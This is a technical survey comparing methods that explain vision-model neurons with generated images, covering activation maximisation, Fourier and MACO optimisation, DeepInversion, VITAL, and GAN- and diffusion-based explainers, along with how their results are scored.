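# Comparing methods that explain vision-model neurons with generated images

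## Explaining a neuron with an image

Feature visualisation is a way to explain part of a neural network with a picture. A vision model such as an image classifier passes an image, stored as a grid of numbers, through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones before. The last layer of a classifier has one output per category ("bee", "volcano"), and its designers know what each output is for, but nobody assigned a purpose to the many thousands of numbers in between. A feature visualisation is an image generated to make one chosen number high, in the hope that a person looking at it can tell what that part of the network responds to.

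Explaining a neuron with an image has a precedent in neuroscience. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) begins with a 1950s experiment in which Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat pictures on a screen while recording from its visual cortex. They found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. The experiment is easier with an artificial network because the experimenter can compute how a small change to each pixel would change the neuron's response.

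### Units and activations

A *unit* is whatever part of the network the picture is meant to explain, and the network that contains it is the *target network*. The unit's *activation*, a(x), is the number it outputs for an image x. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) defines the unit as a function from images to a single real number, which includes the whole computation from the pixels to the neuron's output.

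There are several ways to reduce a unit's response to a single number. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, so each of its channels produces a map with one value per position. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, distinguish the value at one position (a neuron) from the whole map (a channel), and used the channel for most of their pictures. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, pool one hidden dimension over all of them. The number can also be read before or after the unit's nonlinearity. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, use the value before it, which is the summed input plus the bias. "The activation" of the same channel may therefore refer to different quantities in different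 papers. Units also differ in scale, and an activation of 16 can be extreme for one and ordinary for another, so Bykov and colleagues standardise each unit over a dataset before comparing units.

A unit can be something other than a single neuron. Olah and colleagues show one neuron that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies, and such mixtures have led researchers to consider other units. *Probing the Probes* (2025) visualises directions in a layer's activation space, each fitted to a concept such as "boat". *SALVE* (2025) visualises the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

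Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, use the word "neurons" for both hidden features and class outputs. The distinction matters little when generating an image but a lot when judging one. A class output has a label, so we can check whether the picture for "bee" contains a bee. A hidden neuron has no label, so a score that checks for the intended class can't be used. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, faced this problem with sparse-autoencoder features and compared methods at roughly the activation reached by the dataset images that activate the feature most strongly.

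The raw output for a class is the *logit*, which can be read as the evidence for that class. The softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities that sum to one, so a class's probability also depends on the other logits. For example, if a classifier has two classes with a logit of 4 each, "bee" has a probability of 50%. Lowering the other class's logit to 0 raises "bee" to 98%, though the evidence for a bee has not changed. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by optimising logits instead of probabilities. They mention the influence of the other logits as the standard explanation, and add that it may simply be harder to optimise through the softmax.

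### What the search maximises

Most methods for making such an image are attempts at one problem: find the x that maximises

a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the activation, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets how heavily that penalty counts against activation. Searching for an input that makes a(x) large is called *activation maximisation*. The usual method is gradient ascent, which starts from random noise, computes how a(x) − λR(x) changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases this value, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed.

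Suppose the unit is the "bee" logit and λ is zero. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose also that changing each number imperceptibly, in whichever direction raises the logit, adds 0.0001 to it. Together, the changes add about 15, which could easily be enough to make "bee" the winning class. (This sum treats the network as linear, which is only roughly right, and only for small changes.) Nothing requires neighbouring pixels to agree, so the result looks like static. A drawing of a bee would also raise the logit, but thousands of pixels would have to change in a coordinated way.

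The gradient itself adds to the problem. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that it often has large high-frequency components, meaning rapid variation from one pixel to the next, whereas natural images mostly vary slowly. Olah and colleagues attribute part of this to layers that skip or pool positions, which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, though they say they do not fully understand the effect. When Zhu and Cangelosi visualise the "bee" output of MobileNet, a small classifier, they therefore optimise the image's frequencies rather than its raw pixels. Nguyen and colleagues' survey includes an image optimised without a penalty that the classifier CaffeNet labels "bell pepper" but no person would recognise as anything.

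R penalises such images. One common choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for static and low for a smooth image. λ must be large enough to suppress the noise, but if it is too large, the best image is a single uniform colour, which explains nothing about the neuron.

The penalty also affects the picture. Zhou and colleagues show that the maximiser of a(x) − λR(x) is the peak of a probability distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)), so R acts as a guess about which images are likely in nature. If the guess favours smooth images, the picture will be smooth whether or not the unit responds to smoothness. They add that in a space with this many dimensions, the peak of a distribution can look unlike a typical sample from it. A few methods do not use this formula. For example, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches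 the internal statistics of real images instead of maximising the activation.

### Three places to find an image

The simplest method is to run every image in a dataset through the target network and keep the few that activate the unit most. These *natural exemplars* serve as a baseline for the other methods. They are real photographs, and Olah and colleagues say they offer variety, since one can also look at images that activate the unit only moderately. But a photograph contains many things at once. Bykov and colleagues found that the validation image that most activated the "Siberian husky" logit of a ResNet18 classifier belonged to the class "dogsled". Having several dogs in one picture pushed the logit very high, and snowy backgrounds seemed to raise it as well. The top image alone could not show how much each contributed. Nguyen and colleagues add that the informative image may not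 be in the dataset, and that the customary top nine may show only one of several kinds of thing that a unit responds to.

Direct optimisation, the second source, builds the image from nothing by the search just described. It can separate what causes the activation from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. If snow does not raise the unit's activation, nothing drives the search to add it. The drawback, apart from noise, is that a run usually gives one extreme example. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose single optimised image suggested the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimised several different images, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur texture. One dataset image that activated the unit showed a spoon of similar texture and colour.

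The third source is a trained generator, a network G that turns a short code h into an image. The search changes the code instead of the pixels, maximising a(G(h)) − λR(h). In Nguyen and colleagues' version, the code has 4,096 numbers and the generator was trained to produce images resembling those in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. A generator used in this way is called a *learned image prior* because it restricts the search to images it can produce. It may be a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained against a second network that is itself trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. It may also be a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in stages, often guided by a text prompt.

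Images from a generator look the most like photographs of all the synthetic images, but their features are the hardest to attribute. Olah and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues both warn that one cannot tell which parts come from the target network and which from the generator. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) explained the same neuron with three text-to-image models, and each model gave the images its own style. The oldest tended towards photorealism and the newest towards a cinematic style, so dramatic lighting in such an image is evidence about the generator.

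Olah and colleagues order all these methods by how strongly they constrain the image, from unpenalised optimisation (the weakest constraint) to dataset search (the strongest). A strong generator falls close to dataset search.

### Early history, 2009 to 2017

Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in 2009, on networks far smaller than today's. Their images were handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural scenes of 12 by 12. Instead of using a penalty, they fixed the overall size of the input, requiring ‖x‖ = ρ. Some limit is necessary because the activation of a first-layer unit is a weighted sum w·x plus a constant, so scaling up a suitable input raises it without bound. With the limit, the best input is ρw/‖w‖, which is the unit's weights rescaled and shown as an image. For deeper units, they ran gradient ascent from nine random starts and kept the result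 with the highest activation. They were surprised that most starts led to much the same pattern, but this was no longer true on patches of 20 by 20 pixels.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, credited that work and applied its approach to convolutional classifiers. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, introduced several new penalties because earlier images were hard to recognise. A 2017 timeline by Olah and colleagues mostly lists ways to constrain the image: total variation, blurring and random jitter in 2015, then a GAN generator in 2016. They combined a frequency representation with small random shifts, rotations and rescalings at every step, and published an image for every channel of the classifier GoogLeNet.

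### Scoring the images

In 2009, Erhan and colleagues compared three techniques by eye and acknowledged that they had no objective measure for the comparison. Later papers mostly report numbers. An *intrinsic score* is a number computed from the generated images and one or more networks, without asking people to perform a task. (Zhou and colleagues use the same phrase more narrowly, for the unit's activation itself.) Such a score may be used to answer any of three questions, and papers do not always state which.

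Running an image through the target network directly measures how strongly it activates the unit. A high activation does not mean that the image is specific to that unit, however. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimised for "hartebeest" is likely to activate the "impala" unit strongly too, perhaps more strongly. Nor does a high activation mean that a person can interpret the image, as the bell pepper example shows.

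Whether the image looks natural is a separate question, usually measured with another network trained on real images or on quality ratings. A natural-looking image, such as the dogsled photograph, may still explain little. Zhou and colleagues concede that preferring natural images may also leave out evidence that the model uses but that does not occur in nature.

An image explains a unit if a person can learn from it what the unit does. Intrinsic scores don't measure this and can at best predict it. Zhou and colleagues give a small example of how activation, image quality and human ratings can disagree. They ran three methods on 100 features at similar average activations, between 15.3 and 16.5. On QualiCLIP, an automatic rating of image quality, MACO, which optimises the image directly through its frequencies, scored 0.42, and DiffExplainer, which optimises a prompt, scored 0.33. Human raters,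 asked how clear a shared concept the images conveyed on a scale of 1 to 4, gave the two methods nearly equal scores of 1.92 and 1.95. The third method, which Zhou and colleagues developed, scored highest on both measures but did not produce the highest activation. The comparison used only four human raters, so it should be treated as a pilot.

### The optimisation budget

All of these numbers depend on how long the search ran. The *optimisation budget* is the steps, network evaluations, restarts, tuning and time that a method may use for one unit. A *run* is one complete optimisation for one unit from one random seed.

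Restarts show the problem most clearly. Suppose the activations reached by one method's runs are normally distributed, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A single run gives 10 on average, while the best of nine gives about 13. A rival method whose runs average 12 is better, but it will lose the comparison if its reported results come from single runs. Erhan and colleagues' best-of-nine rule was a sensible way to find a good image, but a table that reports only the best run leaves out the other eight.

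The number of rounds also affects the result. In each round of LINE, a language model proposes a phrase, a text-to-image model draws it five times, and the neuron's average activation on those images is the phrase's score. Zaigrajew and colleagues extended LINE from 10 rounds to 20. The best activation found so far, which by definition cannot fall, rose quickly over the first five or six rounds and steadily until about the fifteenth, then levelled off. Stopping at round five would have made the same method look weaker.

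The number of optimization steps does not fully measure how much compute a method uses, because some steps take more compute than others. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps per image, and Zhu and Cangelosi used 1,000. Those steps run through the target network alone, while a step in a method that uses a generator also runs forwards and backwards through the generator. The compute used for tuning is even harder to measure, because researchers seldom report the settings they tried and dropped.

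Olah and colleagues found that optimising in a frequency representation gave images that looked much better and developed faster. But they wrote that a really fair comparison was hard because of the hyperparameters, the settings each version needs. They could not tell whether the new representation led to different images or only reached the same ones sooner. Ordinary gradient descent was still improving after exponentially more steps.

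## Methods that optimise the image directly

Direct methods use gradients to build an image from noise, without a trained generator. Four of them, Fourier feature visualisation, MACO, DeepInversion and VITAL, appear repeatedly in published comparisons.

The first two methods represent an image by its frequencies instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The Fourier transform turns pixels into magnitudes and phases, and the inverse transform turns them back.

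| Method | What the search changes | What the search aims for | What it takes from real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier (2017) | magnitude and phase of every wave | high activation | correlations between colours |
| MACO (2023) | phase only | high activation | average magnitude of every wave |
| DeepInversion (2019) | pixels of a batch of images | the chosen class, with typical feature statistics | statistics stored in the target network |
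| VITAL (2025) | pixels | features distributed as in reference images | about 50 reference images per unit |

### Fourier feature visualisation

The Fourier method comes from *Feature Visualization*, the 2017 article by Olah and colleagues. It needs only the target network and a unit. Its variables are the Fourier coefficients, one complex number z per wave, which encodes both magnitude and phase. To produce an image, the method multiplies each coefficient by a fixed weight w, which is large for broad waves and small for fine ones, and applies the inverse transform F⁻¹. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the goal as finding the z that maximises

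E_τ[ a(τ(F⁻¹(w ⊙ z))) ]

Here ⊙ means multiplying element by element, τ is a random transformation of the image, and E_τ is the average over such transformations. In practice, each step uses a new random transformation.

The weights do not rule out any image, but they change how fast the search moves in each direction. Let c = wz be the coefficient that ends up in the image. The gradient with respect to z is w times the gradient with respect to c, and a step in z then moves c by w times that step. Plain gradient ascent therefore moves c in proportion to w². If a broad wave has a weight of 10 and a fine wave has a weight of 1, the same gradient moves the broad wave 100 times as far. (Olah and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that roughly evens out step sizes between variables, so the ratio in their case was probably closer to 10.)

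This technique is called preconditioning. Natural images have most of their energy in broad waves, so Olah and colleagues scaled the waves to have equal energy. They also measured how colours correlate in the training set and removed that correlation from the variables being optimised. Fine waves can still build up if the gradient consistently increases them. But preconditioning seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even when the researchers switched off every other form of regularisation.

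The transformations penalise static differently, by disrupting the exact alignment with the network's filters that static needs to activate a unit. A drawing of a bee still looks like a bee after a small shift. At each step, Olah and colleagues padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding.

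The method thus assumes that natural images consist mostly of broad waves, and that whatever the unit detects survives small movements. These assumptions are reasonable but were not enough for newer networks. Fel and colleagues used the method on a vision transformer, making ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and averaged the magnitudes of their waves. The images had much more energy in fine waves than real ImageNet photographs did. They saw no such excess in images made for older networks such as VGG, and suggest that the extra weight on broad waves may stop working when a network is very deep.

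### MACO: fixing the magnitudes

Fel and colleagues responded by taking the magnitudes away from the search. Their method, magnitude constrained optimisation (MACO), writes each coefficient as z = re^{iφ}, where r is the magnitude and φ the phase. It sets r to the average magnitude over a collection of natural images, r = E_{x∼D}|F(x)|, and never changes it. The search looks for the phases

φ* = argmax_φ E_τ[ a(τ(F⁻¹(r ⊙ e^{iφ}))) ]

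and the output is the image F⁻¹(r ⊙ e^{iφ*}). This halves the number of variables and removes the need to choose λ, because there is no penalty to balance against the activation.

MACO uses two transformations. It adds random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel, then cuts out a crop that averages a quarter of the image and enlarges it. The Fourier baseline in the same paper used ten transformations from Lucid, the software library that accompanied the 2017 article, partly to limit fine waves. Fel and colleagues report that deeper networks generally need more and stronger transformations. MACO relies less on transformations because it prevents fine waves from growing at all.

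The crops and noise still matter. On FlexiViT, a vision transformer, MACO's images reached an average logit of about 5 with both transformations, 8.2 without the crops, and 11.7 without either. Removing the transformations also made the images less realistic on both of the paper's measures. Natural magnitudes alone therefore do not prevent adversarial patterns, because the search can still arrange the phases of the waves into an image that the network responds to strongly but a person cannot interpret.

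"Fourier" can refer to different sets of transformations in different papers, so it helps to check which ones a paper used. Görgün and colleagues gave their Fourier baseline MACO's two transformations instead of Lucid's ten, so the "Fourier" scores in the two papers are for different methods.

The case for fixing magnitudes rests on psychophysics. Fel and colleagues state that people recognise objects by phase and not by magnitude, and cite five studies. These studies may not all support the claim, since the title of one, by Guyader and colleagues, states that "rapid scene categorization is an amplitude-based process" (amplitude is another word for magnitude). However, recognising an object and categorising a scene are different tasks, so both claims may be true.

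A more practical problem is that an average spectrum does not fit every image. A photograph full of fine, regular stripes has one unusually strong wave, at the frequency of the stripes. MACO holds that wave to its average magnitude, so it cannot fill an image with high-contrast stripes even if the unit detects stripes. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may need to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal what a model relies on, including spurious features.

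MACO's images also contain repeated and irrelevant patterns. The crops may be partly responsible, because if the network receives only a quarter of the image at a time, the image that activates the unit most on average has something in every quarter that activates it. Görgün and colleagues give two examples of irrelevant content from the classifier ResNet50. The network gave MACO's "tiger" image a probability of 58% for tiger and 16% for apiary. It classified the "Maltese dog" image as a silky terrier, with coral reef as the second most probable class.

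Fel and colleagues partly deal with unimportant regions when they display the image. During the search, they save the gradient at each pixel, average it over all steps, and make pixels with small average gradients transparent. The mask takes almost no extra computation, but it does not affect the search, so it can only hide clutter that the search produces.

### DeepInversion: matching stored statistics

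Yin, Molchanov and colleagues originally designed DeepInversion in *Dreaming to Distill* (2019) to train a new network to imitate an existing classifier without the original training images. DeepInversion uses the classifier itself to generate substitutes for those images. Later papers adopted the method as a baseline for feature visualisation because its images look fairly realistic.

DeepInversion relies on batch normalisation, a type of layer common in convolutional networks. During training, this layer rescales each channel using the channel's mean and variance over the current batch of images. It also keeps running averages of both for use after training. These averages summarise the activations that the training images produced at that depth in the network.

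The method starts with a batch of images made of random noise and a class label y for each. It changes the pixels to minimise

L = CE(x, y) + α₁TV(x) + α₂‖x‖ + α₃ Σ_l ( ‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + ‖σ²_l(x) − v_l‖ )

CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the classifier gives the label a high probability. TV is total variation, and ‖x‖ penalises large pixel values. In the last term, μ_l and σ²_l are the batch's channel means and variances at layer l, and m_l and v_l are the running averages stored there. The output is the whole batch of images. The equations include no random transformations, but Görgün and colleagues applied small random shifts when they ran the method.

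The last term makes a large difference. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, Yin and colleagues trained a new network only on generated images. It reached 30% accuracy on real images when they left out the term and 91% when they included it.

DeepInversion gives no pictures for hidden neurons because its loss requires a class label, which a hidden neuron lacks. Replacing the cross-entropy with the neuron's activation would make it a new method, and the stored statistics would still describe all training images instead of the ones that activate this neuron. DeepInversion is also hard to apply to vision transformers, because they normally use layer normalisation, which computes a fresh mean and variance for every input and stores neither, so the last term of the loss has nothing to match.

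Yin and colleagues assume that each channel's values follow a Gaussian distribution, which a mean and a variance describe completely. Real activations often don't follow a Gaussian. Suppose a channel detects a bee's eye. Its values at four positions might be 0, 0, 0 and 4 in a photograph of one bee, and 2, 2, 2 and −2 in a generated image with the eye in three places. Both sets have a mean of 1 and a variance of 3, so the last term does not distinguish them.

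The statistics also cover the whole batch and every class, so a single image of a volcano would have to match the average of volcanoes, bees and everything else in the training set. This may be why Görgün and colleagues found the method very sensitive to batch size. They also note irrelevant backgrounds, as in the image for "candle", and patches of blue and yellow in the image of a dog.

Yin and colleagues saw the backgrounds more favourably, citing the forest below a volcano and the water around a catamaran as signs of realism. Such scenery is useful for training a new network but ambiguous as an explanation of the "volcano" output, because the forest may be there to raise the probability of "volcano" or only to bring the image's statistics closer to those of a typical photograph. They also observed that backgrounds and colours are often similar across images, with plain green for grass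 and blue for ocean. They suggested that the classifier may retain only what it needs to tell classes apart, or that starting every image from the same kind of noise may lead to similar results.

### VITAL: matching reference images

VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, also matches statistics, but it uses the full distribution of activations in a small set of reference images chosen for the unit, rather than the training set's mean and variance. For a class output, the references are 50 random training images of that class. For a hidden unit, Görgün and colleagues cut the training images into patches and kept the 50 that activated the unit most strongly, with at most one from each image.

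VITAL starts from a random image and changes its pixels. At several layers, it compares each channel's activations with those of the references. It adds small penalties for total variation and large pixel values, and shifts the image slightly at each step. The output is one image, displayed with a transparency mask like MACO's.

The comparison uses a *sort-matching loss* from work on style transfer, the task of repainting one image in the style of another. It works as follows for one channel with four positions.

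Suppose two reference images give the values (0, 6, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 8, 3). Sorting each from low to high gives (0, 1, 1, 6) and (0, 1, 3, 8), and averaging the sorted lists gives (0, 1, 2, 7). If the generated image gives z = (5, 1, 4, 2), each value in z gets the target with the same rank. The largest value, 5, gets the target 7, the smallest value, 1, gets the target 0, and the full list of targets is (7, 0, 2, 1).

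| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated value | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Target | 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Difference | −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The loss is the average squared difference, (4 + 1 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2.5. Minimising it raises the value at position 1 and lowers the other three, so one strong response replaces several moderate ones. VITAL discourages repetition in this way, unless the reference images also contain it. The mean and variance could not distinguish one eye from three in the bee example above, but the sort-matching loss there is 4.

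Sorting also lets the bee appear anywhere. Comparing responses position by position would require a strong response at position 2 for the first reference and at position 3 for the second, and averaging the two would blur them together.

Some methods compare distributions more closely than mean and variance allow, with less computation than sorting. Kalischek, Wegner and Schindler (*In the light of feature distributions*, 2021) also found that the usual statistics in style transfer align distributions only partially. They matched further moments, such as skewness, instead of sorting. Görgün and colleagues say that VITAL would work with other matching algorithms.

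#### Weighting by relevance

If a hidden unit detects ears and most of its reference patches also contain grass, a loss that matches every channel also rewards grass. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score before matching. They compute the scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the unit's activation among the neurons of the preceding layers according to how much each contributed. In their example of an ear detector, one earlier channel responds to the ears and another to the background. Both are highly active, but only the ear channel has high relevance.

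VITAL does not use relevance for class outputs by default. When Görgün and colleagues used it for "agaric", a class of mushroom, only the cap and the colour of its spore print remained, which suggests that the classifier makes little use of the stem. They note that the default image, which shows the whole mushroom, is easier for people to recognise, while the image without the stem shows more faithfully what the network relies on.

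#### Where VITAL fails

VITAL assumes that the reference images represent what the unit responds to, so the quality of its results depends on how well they are chosen. When the references were random images unrelated to the class, the generated images were incoherent. Adding 20 images from other classes to the references made the generated images much harder for CLIP to recognise, although the target network still classified nearly all of them as intended.

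The loss also discards the arrangement of an object's parts. It sorts each channel separately, so it doesn't directly require the "eye" and "ear" channels to respond near each other. Matching deeper layers restores some of the arrangement because their channels respond to larger parts of objects. In tests on ResNet50, matching only early layers gave colours and textures, while deeper layers added shape along with more high-frequency noise. Görgün and colleagues attribute the unrealistic structure of their Persian cat and husky images to the distribution matching. People also had trouble with complex objects such as ambulances and vacuum cleaners. On one vision transformer, the images for "scorpion" and "water snake" did not clearly show the animal.

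### Maximising and matching are different goals

Only some of the four methods maximise a(x) − λR(x). Fourier and MACO search for the image that activates the unit most, among the images that their variables and transformations favour. DeepInversion raises the probability of a class, which also depends on the other logits, while keeping the features typical. In VITAL's loss for a class output, the class enters only through the labels of the reference photographs, and the output itself does not appear.

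In the "Siberian husky" example, maximising the logit favours snow only if snow raises the logit, but VITAL without relevance weighting adds snow if the reference photographs contain it, even if the logit doesn't depend on it. Its image is therefore better described as the network's representation of a typical husky photograph than as an input that maximises the husky logit. For a hidden unit, the image is more closely tied to the unit, because VITAL uses the unit's activation to select the references and relevance to filter their features.

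Maximisation has the opposite weakness, because it can push responses well beyond those to natural images. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, used gradient ascent on a model that predicts human brain activity from images. For the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, the optimised images produced a predicted response about four times that for a natural photograph of a face. They interpret these images as adversarial "super-stimuli" rather than typical examples of what the region prefers.

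These differences affect any comparison, because a score based on activation measures what Fourier and MACO optimise, while a score based on similarity to real features is close to what VITAL optimises, as Görgün and colleagues acknowledge for FID. But a method can still do badly on the score that matches its objective. In their tests on hidden units, VITAL's images produced higher activations than those from Fourier or MACO.

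### Units that respond to several things

All four methods, as described so far, give one kind of picture per unit. This is a problem for a *multifaceted* unit, which responds to several different-looking versions of one thing. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) give the example of the "grocery store" output, which must respond to both rows of produce and a shopfront. They argue that a search starting from noise may build fragments of different versions in different parts of the image, producing an incoherent mixture.

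The solution is to choose the starting image carefully. The method records a late layer's activations for each of the roughly 1,300 training images in a class, reduces these activations to two dimensions, groups the images into ten clusters, and averages the 15 images nearest to each cluster's centre. Each blurry average then becomes the starting point for ordinary activation maximisation. For "bell pepper", this gave separate images of red, yellow and green peppers, alone or in groups. However, the network's top labels for two of the "grocery store" images were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second, which makes sense given how many of the training photographs show rows of fruit.

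The same paper offers an explanation for repeated fragments. A gradient step for "ostrich" can make an existing ostrich more vivid and can also start a new one elsewhere, and the gradient does not separate the two effects. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the repetition by first producing a single blurry object with heavy smoothing, then refining the centre of the image more than the edges. This works only if the image should contain a single central object, which is a reasonable assumption for ImageNet classes but less so for a hidden unit that detects texture.

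In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues optimised several images together without a dataset, rewarding them for being different. For each image, they computed how strongly every pair of channels i and j responds at the same positions, G_ij = Σ a_i a_j, and penalised the cosine similarity between the G of one image and the G of another. They warn that the pressure to differ can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, and may separate the images in unnatural ways. For example, one unit responded to several kinds of ball, but the method did not cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls.

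A *polysemantic* unit, in contrast, responds to unrelated things. Görgün and colleagues found a channel in ResNet50 that responds to burritos and dogs' bodies, and another that responds to mattresses and race cars. They clustered 1,000 patches for each channel and ran VITAL once per cluster, which gave a separate image for each concept. The researcher has to choose the number of clusters, which determines the number of images.

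### Direct methods in 2025 and 2026

VITAL is the main new algorithm of this kind from the past two years. Much of the other recent work applies older algorithms to new kinds of unit. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses the Fourier method on the features of a sparse autoencoder, with images of only 128 by 128 pixels. *SALVE* also visualises sparse autoencoder features, but it optimises pixels, with penalties on total variation and large values, and applies random transformations. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to maximise the summed activation of all the neurons that contributed to a decision.

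*Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) uses a network that passes its data through the same block 12 times, so one neuron can be visualised at successive passes. For the three neurons shown, the images changed from simple periodic textures at early passes to more structured patterns at later ones. The result is suggestive, but it covers only three neurons, and direct methods also tend to produce periodic textures when they fail.

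Researchers disagree about whether direct methods are still worth using now that image generators are so good. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), another study of models that predict brain activity, favours them because they work with ordinary pretrained networks, whereas methods built on GANs or diffusion models suit only a small set of architectures. Zhou and colleagues object that hand-designed constraints, including those of Fourier, MACO and VITAL, may introduce biases of their own. The criticism is fair, but these biases are at least easy to describe. MACO's is an average spectrum, and VITAL's is a list of 50 images that anyone can inspect.

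## Methods that search through a diffusion model or other image generator

A trained generator can replace MACO's average spectrum or VITAL's reference photographs. Methods that use a generator differ mainly in which of its inputs the search may change, and that choice limits what a picture can show about a unit.

### Searching the code of a GAN-style generator

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced the approach. The first layers of the classifier CaffeNet serve as an encoder E, which turns a photograph x into a list of features y = E(x), and the generator G learns to turn y back into the photograph. Training rewards G when its image resembles the original, when the two images have similar features, and when a second network fails to distinguish G's image from a real one.

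After training, the search starts from a new code y and changes it to maximise

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The gradient runs from the unit through the target network to the image, and from there through the generator to the code.

The generator has only learned from codes that real photographs produce, and a search can easily leave that range. The penalty (λ = 0.005) is too weak to prevent this, so Nguyen and colleagues measured the standard deviation of each number in the code over real photographs, and kept that number between zero and three standard deviations. This crude limit substantially improved the images.

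The choice of layer also mattered. Codes from CaffeNet's fully connected layers produced coherent objects, while codes from its convolutional layers produced repeated fragments. One explanation is that each number in a convolutional code describes a small area, so the search has to coordinate many areas without anything that represents, for example, how many robins the image contains. Convolutional codes are also longer, which may make the search harder.

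The images were best when the target network was CaffeNet itself. They were still good for a similar network trained to recognise places, less good for GoogLeNet, and worse for the 50-layer ResNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the cause is either the difference in architecture from the encoder or the difficulty of passing gradients through a deeper network. Either way, a worse picture for a ResNet unit than for a CaffeNet unit doesn't show that the ResNet unit is harder to interpret. The generator also produced poor faces, including for hidden units that respond to faces.

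They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was. They chose λ, the learning rate and the number of iterations by trying random settings and keeping those that gave the best-looking images.

### From noise to an image in a few steps

The newer methods are *diffusion explainers*, which steer a diffusion model so that its images activate a chosen unit. Most use Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Its autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, the *latent*, and has a decoder D that turns a latent back into an image. The text encoder from CLIP, a model that places images and text in one space, turns the prompt into a list of vectors. A denoising network starts from a latent of random noise, z_T, and removes the noise over T steps, using the prompt's vectors at each step.

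Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, use a common rule for these steps, called DDIM:

ẑ = (z_t − √(1−α_t) · ε) / √α_t

z_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · ẑ + √(1−α_{t−1}) · ε

Here ε is the network's prediction of the noise in z_t, and α_t rises towards 1 as the noise disappears. The first line subtracts the predicted noise to estimate the clean latent, ẑ. The second line adds back a smaller amount of that noise. Suppose one number in z_t is 1, α_t is 0.36, and the predicted noise is 0.5. The clean estimate is (1 − 0.8 × 0.5)/0.6 = 1. If α is 0.64 at the next step, the new value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.

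DDIM makes no random draws during sampling, so the starting noise and the prompt fully determine the image. Because every operation is also differentiable, a gradient can pass from the unit back to the prompt or the starting noise.

Searching through a diffusion model with gradients is difficult because computing the gradient requires the intermediate values from every pass through the denoising network, and diffusion can take hundreds of passes. *DiffExplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using *latent consistency models*. As a latent changes from noise into an image, it follows a path with a fixed endpoint, and a consistency model learns to predict that endpoint from any point on the path. One prediction is imprecise, so the sampler usually adds some noise and predicts again, but fewer than ten steps are enough, and *DEXTER* uses four.

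Augustin and colleagues instead keep the DDIM steps and use *gradient checkpointing*, which stores only some of the intermediate values and recomputes the others when calculating the gradient. This saves memory but takes more computation.

### DiffExplainer: a prompt without words

DiffExplainer searches for a prompt. A text encoder normally begins by looking up a vector for each word. Pennisi and colleagues use a *soft prompt*, in which the search can freely change at least one of these vectors, so it need not correspond to any word. Ordinary words can come before the adjustable part. For example, starting with "the shape of" or "a texture of" directs the search towards shapes or textures.

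Let G(z, t) be the image that the diffusion model produces from starting noise z and prompt t. For a class y, the method looks for the prompt that minimises

E_z[ CE(G(z, t), y) ]

and for a hidden unit, it looks for the prompt that maximises

E_z[ a(G(z, t)) ]

CE is the cross-entropy, as in DeepInversion, and E_z is the average over starting noise. Neither formula includes a penalty R, because the generator serves the same purpose.

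Averaging over z prevents the search from overfitting to one noise sample. Suppose one prompt gives an activation of 20 with one noise sample and 2 with any other, while another prompt always gives 12. A search that used only the first sample would prefer the first prompt, even though the second gives a higher activation with every other sample. Pennisi and colleagues therefore draw new noise at every step. The gradient varies from step to step, but on average it points towards prompts that give high activations across noise samples.

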